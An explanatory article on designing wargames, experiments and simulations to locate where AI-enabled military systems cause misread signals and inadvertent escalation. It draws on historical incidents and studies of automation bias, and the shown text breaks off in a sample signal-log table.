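# Wargames and simulations for finding where AI-enabled military systems cause miscommunication

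## What is miscommunication between people and military machines, and what kinds of exercise look for it?

Miscommunication between people and military machines happens when a person or an automated system misinterprets something that another person or system did. For example, a radar operator might accept a false track from the software, or a captain might mistake a collision-avoidance program's manoeuvre for a threat. In a crisis between armed states, such an error can start fighting that neither government wanted. These crises are rare, and few have yet involved much automation, so researchers and armed forces stage artificial ones through discussions, games, trials and computer simulations, where they can observe how signals are misread without loss of life.

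Armed forces are already giving AI systems tasks in which miscommunication could occur. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the US Department of Defense has more than 300 AI projects in development. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of these projects, whose tasks included identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The sample is small, and the answers concern risk in general rather than misread signals.

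### Signals, misreadings and escalation

A signal is an act, message or visible posture that one side uses to tell another about its intentions. It can be a message, such as the warning Saddam Hussein received in the first Gulf War against using chemical weapons, or an act, such as moving a destroyer towards a disputed island.

A misreading occurs when the receiver's interpretation differs from what the sender meant or from what happened. The definition includes what happened because sometimes there is no sender. In August 1964, two days after North Vietnamese patrol boats attacked the destroyer USS Maddox, the Maddox and a second destroyer defended themselves for hours against further attacks that never took place. The United States responded with air strikes on North Vietnamese naval facilities, and within days Congress authorised the president to use force in defence of South Vietnam.

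The episode appears in *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND monograph on managing escalation. The monograph defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Escalation therefore depends on perception, a point Johnson (2021) treats as central in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*. A state can send a signal without intending to cross a threshold, and its rival can still believe that it has crossed one.

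Accidental escalation happens when an event nobody ordered makes a conflict worse. On 24 August 1940, a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when a deliberate act worsens a conflict in a way the actor did not expect. In late 1950, United Nations forces advanced through North Korea towards the Chinese border. Beijing had tried to communicate that it would enter the war, but its message was too subtle, and it did not realise that Washington had missed it. Later work on Chinese records suggests that the threshold for intervention was the 38th parallel, much further south than the approach to the Yalu river, which historians had long assumed was the trigger. Scholars took about forty years to reach that conclusion, which suggests how hard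 it is for a military staff to identify such a threshold during a campaign.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Threats do not prevent inadvertent escalation, because the side that causes it does not know it is making a choice. *Dangerous Thresholds* recommends explaining the threshold to that side. Accidents usually start at the front line. Reliable equipment, training and clear rules of engagement (orders on when a unit may use force) reduce accidents there but do not eliminate them.

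Escalation involving automated weapons can be hard to classify as either deliberate or accidental. Suppose an armed vessel follows its program exactly and fires on the wrong ship. Nobody ordered that shot, so it looks accidental, but somebody deliberately sent the vessel out with permission to fire and misjudged what would follow. *Dangerous Thresholds* allows for such mixed cases. A commander who retaliates after a false report of an attack is escalating on purpose, yet the case resembles an accident. An exercise that records only the vessel's shot will miss the decision to send it out and the misjudgment behind that decision.

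### Four directions of reading

Deterrence used to consist of people trying to understand other people. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND study, argues that AI adds more pathways that understanding has to pass through. Johnson's *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* likewise considers human-to-machine deterrence alongside the human-to-human kind. There are four pathways, depending on who interprets and who is observed: person reads person, person reads machine, machine reads person, and machine reads machine. A machine "reads" only in the sense that its software turns sensor data into a label, a ranking or an action.

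An invented encounter shows how they differ. An uncrewed vessel has been shadowing a foreign frigate for six hours from two miles away. Its operator sits in a control room ashore. The frigate's captain radios a warning to keep clear, and shortly afterwards the vessel turns sharply away.

| What caused the turn | Is it a signal? | What a misreading could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| The operator ordered the vessel to give way | Yes, of restraint | The captain sees an attack beginning and fires on a vessel that was leaving |
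| The data link failed, and the vessel is heading for a preset meeting point | No | The captain credits the rival with a concession, and takes the vessel's later return for bad faith |
| A navigation rule steered the vessel clear of a fishing boat | No | The captain looks for a hostile purpose behind a routine manoeuvre |
| The vessel is opening the range before an attack | No; the attacker wants to hide it | The captain relaxes and stands the crew down |

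The captain treats the vessel as an extension of the officer ashore and asks what that officer wants. Crisis diplomacy has always depended on judging intentions in this way. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* recalls that President Kennedy's central question in the Cuban missile crisis was how far the Soviet Union would go, more than what it had placed on the island. It also describes people as hard-wired to assume intention where none exists. Because the captain has just issued a warning, the vessel's turn looks like a reply, even if a broken antenna caused it.

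*A person reads a machine.* To work out what the vessel's software is doing, the captain would have to know how the vessel behaves when it loses its link and which navigation rules it follows. She may assume that the rival programmed it much as her own navy would. The operator ashore can also misread his own machine. If his display freezes at the last known position, he may be unable to tell whether the cause is jamming, a fault or a collision. If he wrongly concludes that it was jamming, he will report a hostile act that never occurred.

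A machine can misread a person's signals. The captain wants to calm things down, so she slows the frigate and returns its guns to their resting position. The vessel's software measures range, bearing, speed and radar emissions, but it won't recognise her gesture as reassurance unless a designer gave it a category for that. If she then follows at a distance to see where the vessel is going, the same measurements show a warship in pursuit. An exploratory RAND study concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding the human signals used in deterrence, especially signals meant to de-escalate. This conclusion is a forecast rather than a measured error rate.

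*Machines responding to machines.* The frigate's combat system ranks nearby contacts by threat. The sharp turn raises the vessel's rank, and the system points a targeting radar at it. The vessel detects the radar and begins to zigzag, which raises its rank again. Before either officer has decided anything, each receives an alert about the other side's machine responding to their own.

In practice the directions overlap. When the captain tries to judge the officer ashore, she uses a display on which software has already labelled the contact.

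### Autonomy settings, and why an observer cannot see them

An autonomy setting determines how much a system may do without a human order. On the lowest setting, the software gives advice and people do the rest. The US Department of Defense policy directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) provides the usual American terms for weapons that do more. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon designed so that a person can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

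Academic writers more often say that a human is "in the loop" when a person must approve each use of force, and "on the loop" when a person supervises and can intervene. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly matches these terms to the semi-autonomous and operator-supervised categories. It also gives an example in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation, which scatters before the swarm arrives. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may then hunt the tanks one by one, so two officers on the same side could disagree about what they have authorised. The article also reports that a White House memorandum told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, so this wording may change.

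The directive leaves out unarmed platforms. If the shadowing vessel carries no weapon, none of these categories applies to it, although its turn could set off the same crisis.

The frigate's captain cannot see the setting, because it lies in software and standing orders and the hull looks the same either way. The Altius drones of the American firm Anduril can carry out a whole mission cycle under an operator's supervision, but the firm's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final call on each target. The Kargu-2, a Turkish strike drone, is a less clear case. In 2021 a UN report described its use in Libya, with no data connection to an operator, against convoys and retreating forces. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes. Since this is still in dispute years later, a captain with a few minutes to decide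 is unlikely to work out whether a vessel is acting on its own.

A setting can also change during a mission. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a drone that circles and then dives on its target), could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the data link. Governments also have reasons to keep such details secret. If a navy announces that its vessels return home when jammed, its rivals learn that they can make the vessels leave by jamming them.

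The setting matters because people respond to what they believe it is. Just Security's article on signalling cites research suggesting that national security experts are less inclined to escalate after a human error, such as an accidental shoot-down, than after an error by an AI-directed system. A side may also change the setting to show resolve, as players did in RAND's 2020 game, but this works only if the other side learns of the change and believes it.

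### Which exercise answers which question

A *tabletop exercise* is a guided discussion in which the organisers describe the encounter and the participants say what they would do. It suits questions about knowledge and authority, such as whether anyone in the room knows what the vessel does when its link fails, and whether the captain may contact the rival's control room directly. It is a poor guide to behaviour under pressure, because with little or no opposition a participant can say "I would wait" without facing any consequences.

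In a *wargame*, players make decisions for opposing sides and deal with the results. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming programme at the Hoover Institution, lists its ingredients as human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario. Such a game can show how a misreading happens and how the other side responds. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) say much of the value lies in the players' reasoning, such as which intelligence a team discounted or whether working as a group made it more aggressive. They therefore consider the debrief essential. A single play can show that a captain might chase the retreating vessel, and why, but not how many captains would.

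Estimating that requires a *repeated experimental game*, in which many groups face the same scenario and the organisers vary one feature of it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, ran crisis games of this type in early 2023. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes them as a randomised control trial whose players had at least ten years of national security experience. The organisers varied what players knew about how far a rival power had built AI into its national security apparatus. In the frigate example, the organisers might tell half the captains that the vessel was remotely controlled and the other half that it was steering itself.

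The approach has had to win acceptance. Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer (2021) write in *Wargaming as a Methodology* that the immersive nature of wargames and the "guild-like communities" around them have often resisted advances in social science. The approach also shares the usual problems of social science, including recruitment, bias, validity and generalisability (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022, *Wargaming for International Relations research*). When every group must face the same scenario, the organisers cannot follow up an interesting move that nobody foresaw.

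A *trial with real operators* puts trained crews at working consoles to answer narrow questions, such as whether the watch officer notices when the status line changes from "remote control" to "link lost", and how long that takes. The Department of Defense directive requires realistic operational testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons against adaptive adversaries, and displays that trained operators can readily understand. A system can pass such a test and still confuse a foreign captain two miles away, who can't see those displays.

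A *computer simulation* replaces the players with rules in code and can run the encounter thousands of times with different delays, sea states and sensor errors. If the rules match the real software, it can estimate how often the two machines would trigger each other. Its results about human interpretation reflect only what the programmers put in. Language-model simulations, in which large language models make the players' decisions, do not solve this problem. As Panda and Reddie argue, they produce data on language models, not on the people who would fight the war.

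Exercises differ in purpose as well as type. Panda and Reddie divide wargames into those that educate and those that answer a question. They split the second group into games that explore a new problem and games designed to be played many times so that organisers can draw inferences. It makes sense to explore before testing. An exploratory game might reveal something nobody had thought to ask about, such as captains treating the vessel's turn as a reply to their own radio warning. Researchers can then test the idea by running the encounter with many crews, having half send a warning and half stay silent.

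Results from a game built for one purpose can mislead when they are used as evidence for another. For example, a training game in which the vessel always turns out to have lost its link is a good way to make crews consider that possibility. But the share of crews who guess right is very weak evidence of how crews would do at sea, because the instructor chose the answer in advance.

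## Where between the sensor and the national leader can a signal be misread?

Suppose the operator ashore orders his uncrewed vessel to turn away from the frigate as a sign of restraint. The signal has to pass through six links before the frigate's government can understand it: the vessel turns, the frigate's radar detects the turn, software labels the contact, a sailor reads the label, staff summarise the event, and a minister, who normally sees only the summary, decides what the rival wants.

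A link's misreading rate is the share of the correct signals reaching it that are misinterpreted there. If each of the six links has a misreading rate of 5 per cent, a signal arrives intact 0.95⁶ of the time, or about 74 per cent, so roughly one signal in four is misread somewhere. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. In practice, an operator who has learned to trust the software will repeat its mistakes, while a sceptical one will catch some of them. An exercise therefore needs to measure how often each link misreads a correct signal and how often it corrects a wrong one.

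### The vessel turns and the radar detects it

The first error can occur before the rival has seen anything. If the data link to the vessel drops for forty seconds, the vessel turns forty seconds late, perhaps just after the rival captain has radioed a second, sharper warning. The captain's crew will then attribute the turn to the wrong message. The operator can also mistake the vessel's mode. He may believe he is steering when the vessel has already returned to its preset route. His order then does nothing, but he still tells his superiors that the vessel gave way.

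At the next link, a radar or satellite can miss an object, give the wrong position for it or report an object that does not exist. An opponent can cause such errors by spoofing, which means transmitting false signals that the sensor processes as real. Natural conditions can cause them too. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. The usual explanation is that the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds.

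Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, calls the Petrov incident the most prominent public example of a machine error nearly triggering nuclear war. It is hard to say how near it came, because officers and political leaders above Petrov would also have had to believe the warning. The case is better evidence of how a person catches a sensor's mistake. Petrov later said he doubted the warning because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and because ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Wargame organisers can remove either reason, by withholding the radar report from half the players or by making the false attack large enough to look plausible, and then count how many players still call it a malfunction.

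Oko used no machine learning. Horowitz worries that an officer in Petrov's position might find it harder to doubt a modern system with a good record, and that a government confident in such a system might employ fewer watch officers or none.

### Software labels the contact

Classification software compares a track with patterns written by programmers or learned from past examples. It is least reliable when the situation differs from those examples. Few navies probably have many recordings of foreign uncrewed vessels withdrawing after a radio warning, so the software may find that the vessel's turn most closely matches an attack craft moving into a firing position. Horowitz points out that developers of nuclear warning software would have to train it on simulated attacks, since no large collection of real ones exists.

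Two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq show the harm a wrong label can cause. Both involved Patriot, an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. On 23 March, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry, the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad for the threat in Iraq, the Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed, and the battery was operating without its full communications equipment. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

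On 2 April a Patriot battery that had been tracking a nonexistent ballistic missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. The crew made the launchers ready while the system was in automatic mode, and it fired without a separate human command. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, set off by an error in an automated aid and made worse by an organisational habit of relying on automatic settings.

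None of the three dead airmen had sent a hostile signal. In the Tornado's case, the battery also had to interpret the lack of a reply to its identification query. An aircraft that does not reply may be an enemy or a friendly one with broken equipment, and a battery crew that fears a missile attack has a strong reason to assume it is an enemy. The same ambiguity would arise if the frigate hailed an uncrewed vessel whose data link had failed.

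### The operator reads the display

People can form a wrong belief from a correct measurement. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this output under extreme stress.

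The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports the narrower claim that Aegis had the right measurements but people had to work out the aircraft's identity from them. The ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members told the captain it was descending and associated it with an F-14 fighter. The ship's large displays did not show altitude, so operators had to read it as a number on a smaller screen and compare successive readings to see whether the aircraft was climbing.

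The difference affects what a navy should fix. If the crew rejected a correct label, the remedy is training in when to trust the system. If they misread a number, a clearer display might have helped more. An exercise that records only the final identification, "hostile" or "civilian", can't show which mistake the crew made.

People can trust automated advice too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. It leads to errors of commission, in which an operator acts on a false alert, and errors of omission, in which the operator misses something because no alert came. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is correct.

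Better software does not necessarily reduce automation bias. In a laboratory study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick that Horowitz describes, people monitoring a task without an aid did better than people with a very reliable but imperfect one. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. To see enough errors in one afternoon, exercise designers may have to make the software fail every few minutes. This teaches players to be suspicious of it, while a watch officer at sea may trust the same software after seeing it label a thousand contacts correctly.

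### How readily people follow a machine's advice

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on the question in a military setting, surveying 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw a partly hidden picture of an aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. A supposed team member then offered an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had completed "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

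Overall, participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the statistical model estimated the rate at 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. The paper's explanation is that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and more knowledge corrects this. People who had failed every practice round changed their answers more than 25 per cent of the time when an algorithm advised them, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect practice scores.

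These figures measure reliance on advice, not error, since a good operator should switch to a correct answer. The upper end of the knowledge curve is also based on little data, because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 respondents answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same task with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the AI's advice against the picture. Civilians did so in 9.0 per cent.

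Those percentages include the rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, the estimates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for factors such as age, practice scores and knowledge of AI. These estimates are the better starting point for judging how often an operator passes on a classifier's mistake. The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's record. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing, but whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made almost no difference.

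The paper reports that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice at nearly the same rate, 44.4 and 45.1 per cent respectively, and concludes that training reduced automation bias but not algorithm aversion. That conclusion looks doubtful. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, about 524 rounds should have included AI advice, and the analysis contains 516. It therefore appears to include rounds in which correct advice confirmed a correct first answer, so the cadet had no reason to switch. If those rounds counted as rejections, the cadets' rate greatly overstates their distrust. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that a participant may have kept an answer out of confidence in it rather than distrust of the algorithm.

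The gap in following wrong advice is more convincing, but it has weaknesses too. The civilians took part three years before the cadets. They also scored only 52 per cent on the practice, about what guessing would produce, while the cadets scored 77 per cent. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Still, the gap remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores.

The bigger problem is that these rates may not apply on a ship. Participants formed their own view before they saw the advice. On many consoles, the label is already on the screen when the operator looks, so the operator may not form an independent judgment first. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, and the cadets worked alone at a computer for a tiny amount of course credit.

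Researchers have so far mostly recorded serving officers' opinions of AI, which are easier to collect than their decisions. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them between 36 and 55. Each officer read nine randomised descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in a large war and rated their trust in it. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for moderately precise ones. Officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence (0.68) than for carrying out strikes.

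Officers' stated trust in AI is a poor guide to their behaviour, since an officer who ticks "distrust" in a classroom can still accept an AI-generated label at three in the morning. But their preference for using AI in intelligence work matters, because a wrong label in an intelligence report looks harmless until somebody acts on it. If officers scrutinise strike recommendations but accept intelligence reports with little checking, errors will tend to enter through the intelligence reports.

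### The staff summarises and the leader infers intent

Between the operator and the minister, officers condense many reports into a short briefing, and software now does part of this work. Using the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data and helps identify targets, twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell of more than two thousand. Kahn and colleagues, who give these figures, add that in the war against Iran the system reportedly delivered information to senior commanders in minutes, down from hours or days. The time saved is valuable in a war, but in a crisis each handover in the slower process also gave somebody a chance to ask where a report came from.

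Qualifications are easy to lose at this stage. Suppose the frigate reports, "Vessel turned sharply, possibly hostile, low confidence, status of its data link unknown." The fleet's staff shortens this to "vessel manoeuvred in a possibly hostile manner", and the minister's briefing says "hostile manoeuvre by uncrewed vessel". Nobody lied, and each editor cut only a few words. A language model asked for three bullet points can drop the same words. It can also add a plausible detail that no one reported (a hallucination), and readers can't tell from the fluent text which sentences are based on sensor data.

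Repetition is another danger. If two automated summaries draw on the same radar track, the minister may count them as two independent confirmations.

Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, argue that AI advice in a fast-moving crisis would affect speed, perception and groupthink among officials. It could speed decisions up or slow them down, because software produces an assessment quickly but a careful leader then has to spend time finding out what it is based on.

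The leader has to infer intent, and knowing that a machine was involved changes the inference. *Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports two survey experiments on US national security experts. The experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. They also thought a fatal accident was more deserving of retaliation if it involved a rival's AI-enabled weapon. Just Security's article describes the same harsher view of machine error.

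Together, the two results suggest that a government might hesitate over an accurate warning from its own software, yet punish a rival for an accident caused by the rival's software. However, the experiments measured reactions to written scenarios, with no opponent to explain, apologise or retaliate. A two-sided game could test whether the harsher judgment would persist after a prompt phone call from the rival government.

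Leaders can also misread events because they see only half of the exchange. Johnson applies an idea from international relations, the security dilemma, in which a step one state takes to protect itself makes another feel less safe. The threatened state responds, and the first state regards the response as unprovoked because it never saw its own step as a threat. In the frigate's case, the minister might learn that the vessel has returned with an armed escort but not that the frigate had first pointed a targeting radar at it. Johnson expects digital systems to speed up such spirals and leave less time to stop them, but the argument is theoretical and no experiment yet supports it.

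### Could awareness of the danger make leaders more careful?

Horowitz makes the main counter-argument, which is that many predictions of disaster assume governments will act against their own obvious interests. Armed forces want their systems to work, so they test them, and doubts about how to test AI fully are already slowing its adoption in the US military. Leaders also dislike giving up control over escalation, especially over nuclear weapons. Knowing that AI can fail may therefore lead them to keep more people involved. Faster detection of a launch could even help, if it gave a leader extra minutes to consider whether a warning was false.

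His model has three periods. In the first, people expect too much of a new technology, and automation bias is the main danger. In the second, after some accidents and disappointments, there is a "trust gap", in which the technology is better than its users believe and they may ignore a correct warning. In the third, expectations come to match performance as users gain experience. He suggests that a small trust gap might help guard against automation bias in nuclear warning. He also expects that a state has little reason to automate in dangerous ways if it is sure it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, and more reason if it fears losing its weapons in a first strike.

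The argument is persuasive about nuclear launch decisions, where the harm from a mistake is obvious and a few senior people make the choices. It is less reassuring about air defence on a frigate. Navies automate air defence because missiles arrive too fast for a long discussion, so caution among senior leaders does not remove the pressure on the crew to decide quickly. Awareness of risk also does not guarantee supervision, as the Government Accountability Office's survey of Pentagon AI projects suggested. Horowitz says the evidence on AI in nuclear systems is too thin for strong empirical claims, and he describes his model as notional.

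The disagreement depends on whether the person at the console shares the caution of the people who buy and authorise the system. The lower error rate among West Point cadets is encouraging, although the study could not show that their training caused it. A direct test would be to brief half the crews on the classifier's past mistakes before the game. If awareness helps, those crews should catch more false labels than the others without rejecting more true ones. Rejecting more of both would mean the briefing had only replaced one kind of error with another.

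### What to look for at each link

Organisers can locate an error only if they record what happened, what each machine displayed and what each person believed at the time. Asking players afterwards what they believed is a weak substitute, because by then they know how the game ended.

| Link | Possible error | Observation that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform behaves | Delay, lost data link or confusion over the mode | The operator's stated belief about the mode differs from the vessel's log at that moment |
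| Sensor detects | Spoofing or a false detection | A second, independent sensor sees nothing, or places the contact elsewhere |
| Software classifies | Unfamiliar data or criteria that are too broad | A small change in speed or heading, with the same true identity, produces a different label |
| Operator reads the display | Misread figure | The altitude or heading that the operator reports aloud differs from the recorded value |
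| Operator weighs the label | Automation bias | The operator accepts a planted false label although contrary evidence is on the screen |
| Operator weighs the label | Algorithm aversion | The operator overrules a correct label and gives distrust of the system as the reason |
| Staff summarises | Lost caveats, invented details or double counting | The briefing omits "possibly" or "low confidence", adds a fact with no source, or cites one track twice |
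| Leader infers intent | Purpose read into an accident, or a response mistaken for an unprovoked act | The leader's written account of the rival's motive differs from the one the rival wrote at the same time |
| Any human link | Too little time | Similar groups with the same evidence and ten more minutes reach a different conclusion |

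## How is an exercise built to expose a misreading?

Organisers have to plan in advance to collect the observations that would reveal an error at a particular link. The plan affects who sits in which room, which mistakes the machine makes and what observers write down.

Lin-Greenberg and colleagues divide building a research wargame into five steps, which Tecott (2022) lists in *Article Review 157*: choosing the type of game, recruiting players, setting the rules, writing the scenario, and collecting and analysing the data. Each step involves trade-offs. For example, a rich scenario absorbs the players but makes it harder to tell which detail influenced them. The right balance depends on the research question, so organisers should settle that first.

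### Name the link under test

The question for a game should specify a communication link, a signal and an error, such as "When the frigate's software correctly labels a vessel as withdrawing, how often does the watch officer still report an attack?" A question like "Does AI make crises worse?" is too broad for one game to answer.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) advises organisers to write a data collection plan before the game and use it to shape the scenario. For the watch officer's question, the plan would call for several withdrawals, a correct label each time and a written report after each one, so a scenario built around a single missile launch would not be enough.

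A written question also gives some protection against the sponsor's influence. Advocates of experimental wargaming warn in Lawfare that sponsors may steer a game towards results that justify a particular programme. A navy that has just bought a classifier, for example, may prefer a finding that its officers need more training to one that faults the classifier. If the organisers have stated in advance what result would count against the classifier, they will find it harder to explain that result away.

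The choice of players also depends on the question. Watch officers should test the display, and senior officials should test the minister's briefing. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues argue that experienced players resemble real decision-makers more closely than ordinary survey respondents. Tecott points out that their situation still differs greatly from that of real decision-makers, since nobody in a game faces the destruction of real cities.

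### Give each cell its own information

The classic form of *Kriegsspiel*, the wargame that Prussian officers developed in the 1820s, uses three tables, one for each side and one for the umpires, who tell each side only what it would know. During the Second World War, the Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit hid the U-boat tracks from players commanding convoy escorts. It also made those players view the game through a restrictive screen, because a real commander would have seen little of the battle.

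To find a misreading within one side, an exercise has to separate the people on that side too. Each person whose interpretation matters needs a separate room and only the channel he or she would have in a crisis. The watch officer on the frigate sees the track and the label, the staff see only the officer's report, and the minister sees only the staff's paragraph. If the officer and the minister sit at the same table, the minister can look at the radar picture, and the exercise no longer tests the reports that would pass between them. Testing all six links this way would take a lot of rooms and people, so organisers may do better to test one or two and supply the rest from a script.

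Only the controllers, who run the game, should know the vessel's true position and mode, but they can easily leak this knowledge. For example, a controller who knows the vessel is harmless may answer the captain's questions in a reassuring tone.

Adjudication can distort the result as well. The UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes rigid adjudication, in which fixed rules decide what happens, from free adjudication, in which umpires use their professional judgment. A semi-rigid system lets umpires overrule the rules. Rigid adjudication suits the sensors and the software, because every group should see the same label after the same turn. Umpires can use judgment for situations the rules don't cover, such as an ally's reply to an unexpected proposal. Tecott warns that adjudicators, who are often short of time and may have a lesson to teach, sometimes steer a game toward the outcome they want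 without admitting it.

Umpires also like to soften extreme results, a practice the UK Ministry of Defence calls moderation. The ministry cautions that moderation can hide how vulnerable a plan is to bad luck. It would also defeat the purpose of an exercise that looks for accidental escalation, because an umpire who cancels an unlikely collision removes the event the exercise was meant to study.

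### Decide what changes and what stays fixed

Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, gives the presence or absence of AI decision support as an example of what an experimental game can vary. Four other factors are good candidates for a study of misreading:

- *Autonomy setting.* The operator steers the vessel in one version, and the vessel steers itself in the other. Organisers also have to decide what the rival captain hears about this.
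- *Stated accuracy.* Half the crews hear that the classifier is right 95 per cent of the time and half hear 80 per cent. The classifier makes the same mistakes at the same moments for everyone, so a difference between the groups comes from what they were told.
- *Speed.* The captain has two minutes to respond in one version and twelve in the other.
- *Quality of communications.* The captain can telephone the rival's control room, or she can only send a text that arrives ten minutes late.

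Four factors with two versions each make 16 possible games, so 24 groups would provide only one or two plays of each. Organisers could still compare the 12 plays that had a working telephone with the 12 that did not, but averaging over the other factors could hide the effect of a particular combination. For example, a fast machine may do far more harm when the telephone isn't working. With so few groups, it is usually better to vary one factor and assign its versions to groups at random.

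Everything else should stay the same, including the forces, the map, the time allowed and each side's objectives. Rewriting a briefing can easily change the objectives by accident. In a 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, a team that simulated a border crisis with AI players reported that the two states avoided war until one received an explicit order to settle the dispute on its own terms. The team played only a few runs of each version, but the result is a good reason to keep the wording of a player's orders identical from group to group.

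This degree of control has a drawback. The UK Ministry of Defence wants players' decisions to drive a wargame and warns against scripts that constrain them. But if the players are entirely free, different groups will soon face different crises. In one, the vessel may have rammed the frigate before it is due to withdraw. A workable compromise is to script the signal and leave its interpretation free. Thirty minutes into every play, the controllers tell the sending side that its government has decided to pull the vessel back. Every captain sees the same withdrawal, observers record how she interprets it, and the game then runs freely. Organisers can compare the captains' first interpretations across groups and treat the rest of the play as exploration.

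### Include reassurance, threats and events that mean nothing

If every signal in a game is a threat, a captain who calls everything hostile is never wrong, and the game trains her to expect hostility. Players who have given up an afternoon for a crisis game also want something to happen. According to an article in War on the Rocks, wargames give players a strong bias towards action that does not match reality.

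Designers need to plan signals of restraint into the game, such as withdrawing a vessel, switching off a targeting radar, returning guns to their resting position or leaving a provocation unanswered. If RAND is right that machines will struggle most with these signals, a game without them would leave out the most likely failures.

Some withdrawals should also be real preparations for an attack, and some should have no meaning. Suppose a captain sees twelve withdrawals, of which six are signals of restraint, three are preparations for an attack and three result from a failed data link. She would be right half the time if she called every one restraint, but only a quarter of the time if she called every one an attack. Those scores depend on the mixture the organisers chose, so a single percentage of correct answers would not show how well she tells the events apart. Organisers need to report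 her errors separately for each kind of event, and she must not know the mixture beforehand.

### Run a version with crewed or manual systems

People also misread each other without AI, so a high misreading rate in a game with AI does not show that the AI caused it. Some groups therefore need to play a version without the AI. The team writing in War on the Rocks complains that most of the self-described analytic wargames it has reviewed did not include enough of these baselines.

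Organisers can remove the automation from the frigate encounter in two ways. They can replace the uncrewed vessel with a crewed patrol boat that makes the same turn, which shows whether the captain interprets a machine differently from a crew. Or they can keep the uncrewed vessel and replace the frigate's classifier with sailors who identify contacts by hand, which shows whether automated labelling adds errors or prevents them. If they change both at once, they will not know which change affected the outcome.

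With a crewed boat, the captain also risks killing people if she fires, so she may hold her fire even if she has misread the turn. Recording only her decision would make the turn look better understood in the crewed version than it was.

### The signal log

The signal log is the exercise's central record. For every signal, it states what the sender meant, what the machine did or reported, what the receiver concluded and how sure the receiver was. These invented entries come from one play of the frigate encounter:

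| Time | What the sender meant | What the machine did or reported | What the receiver concluded | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:31 | The operator ashore ordered the vessel to give way | The vessel turned 40 seconds late; the frigate's software displayed "attack manoeuvre" | The captain thought the vessel was preparing to fire | 70% |
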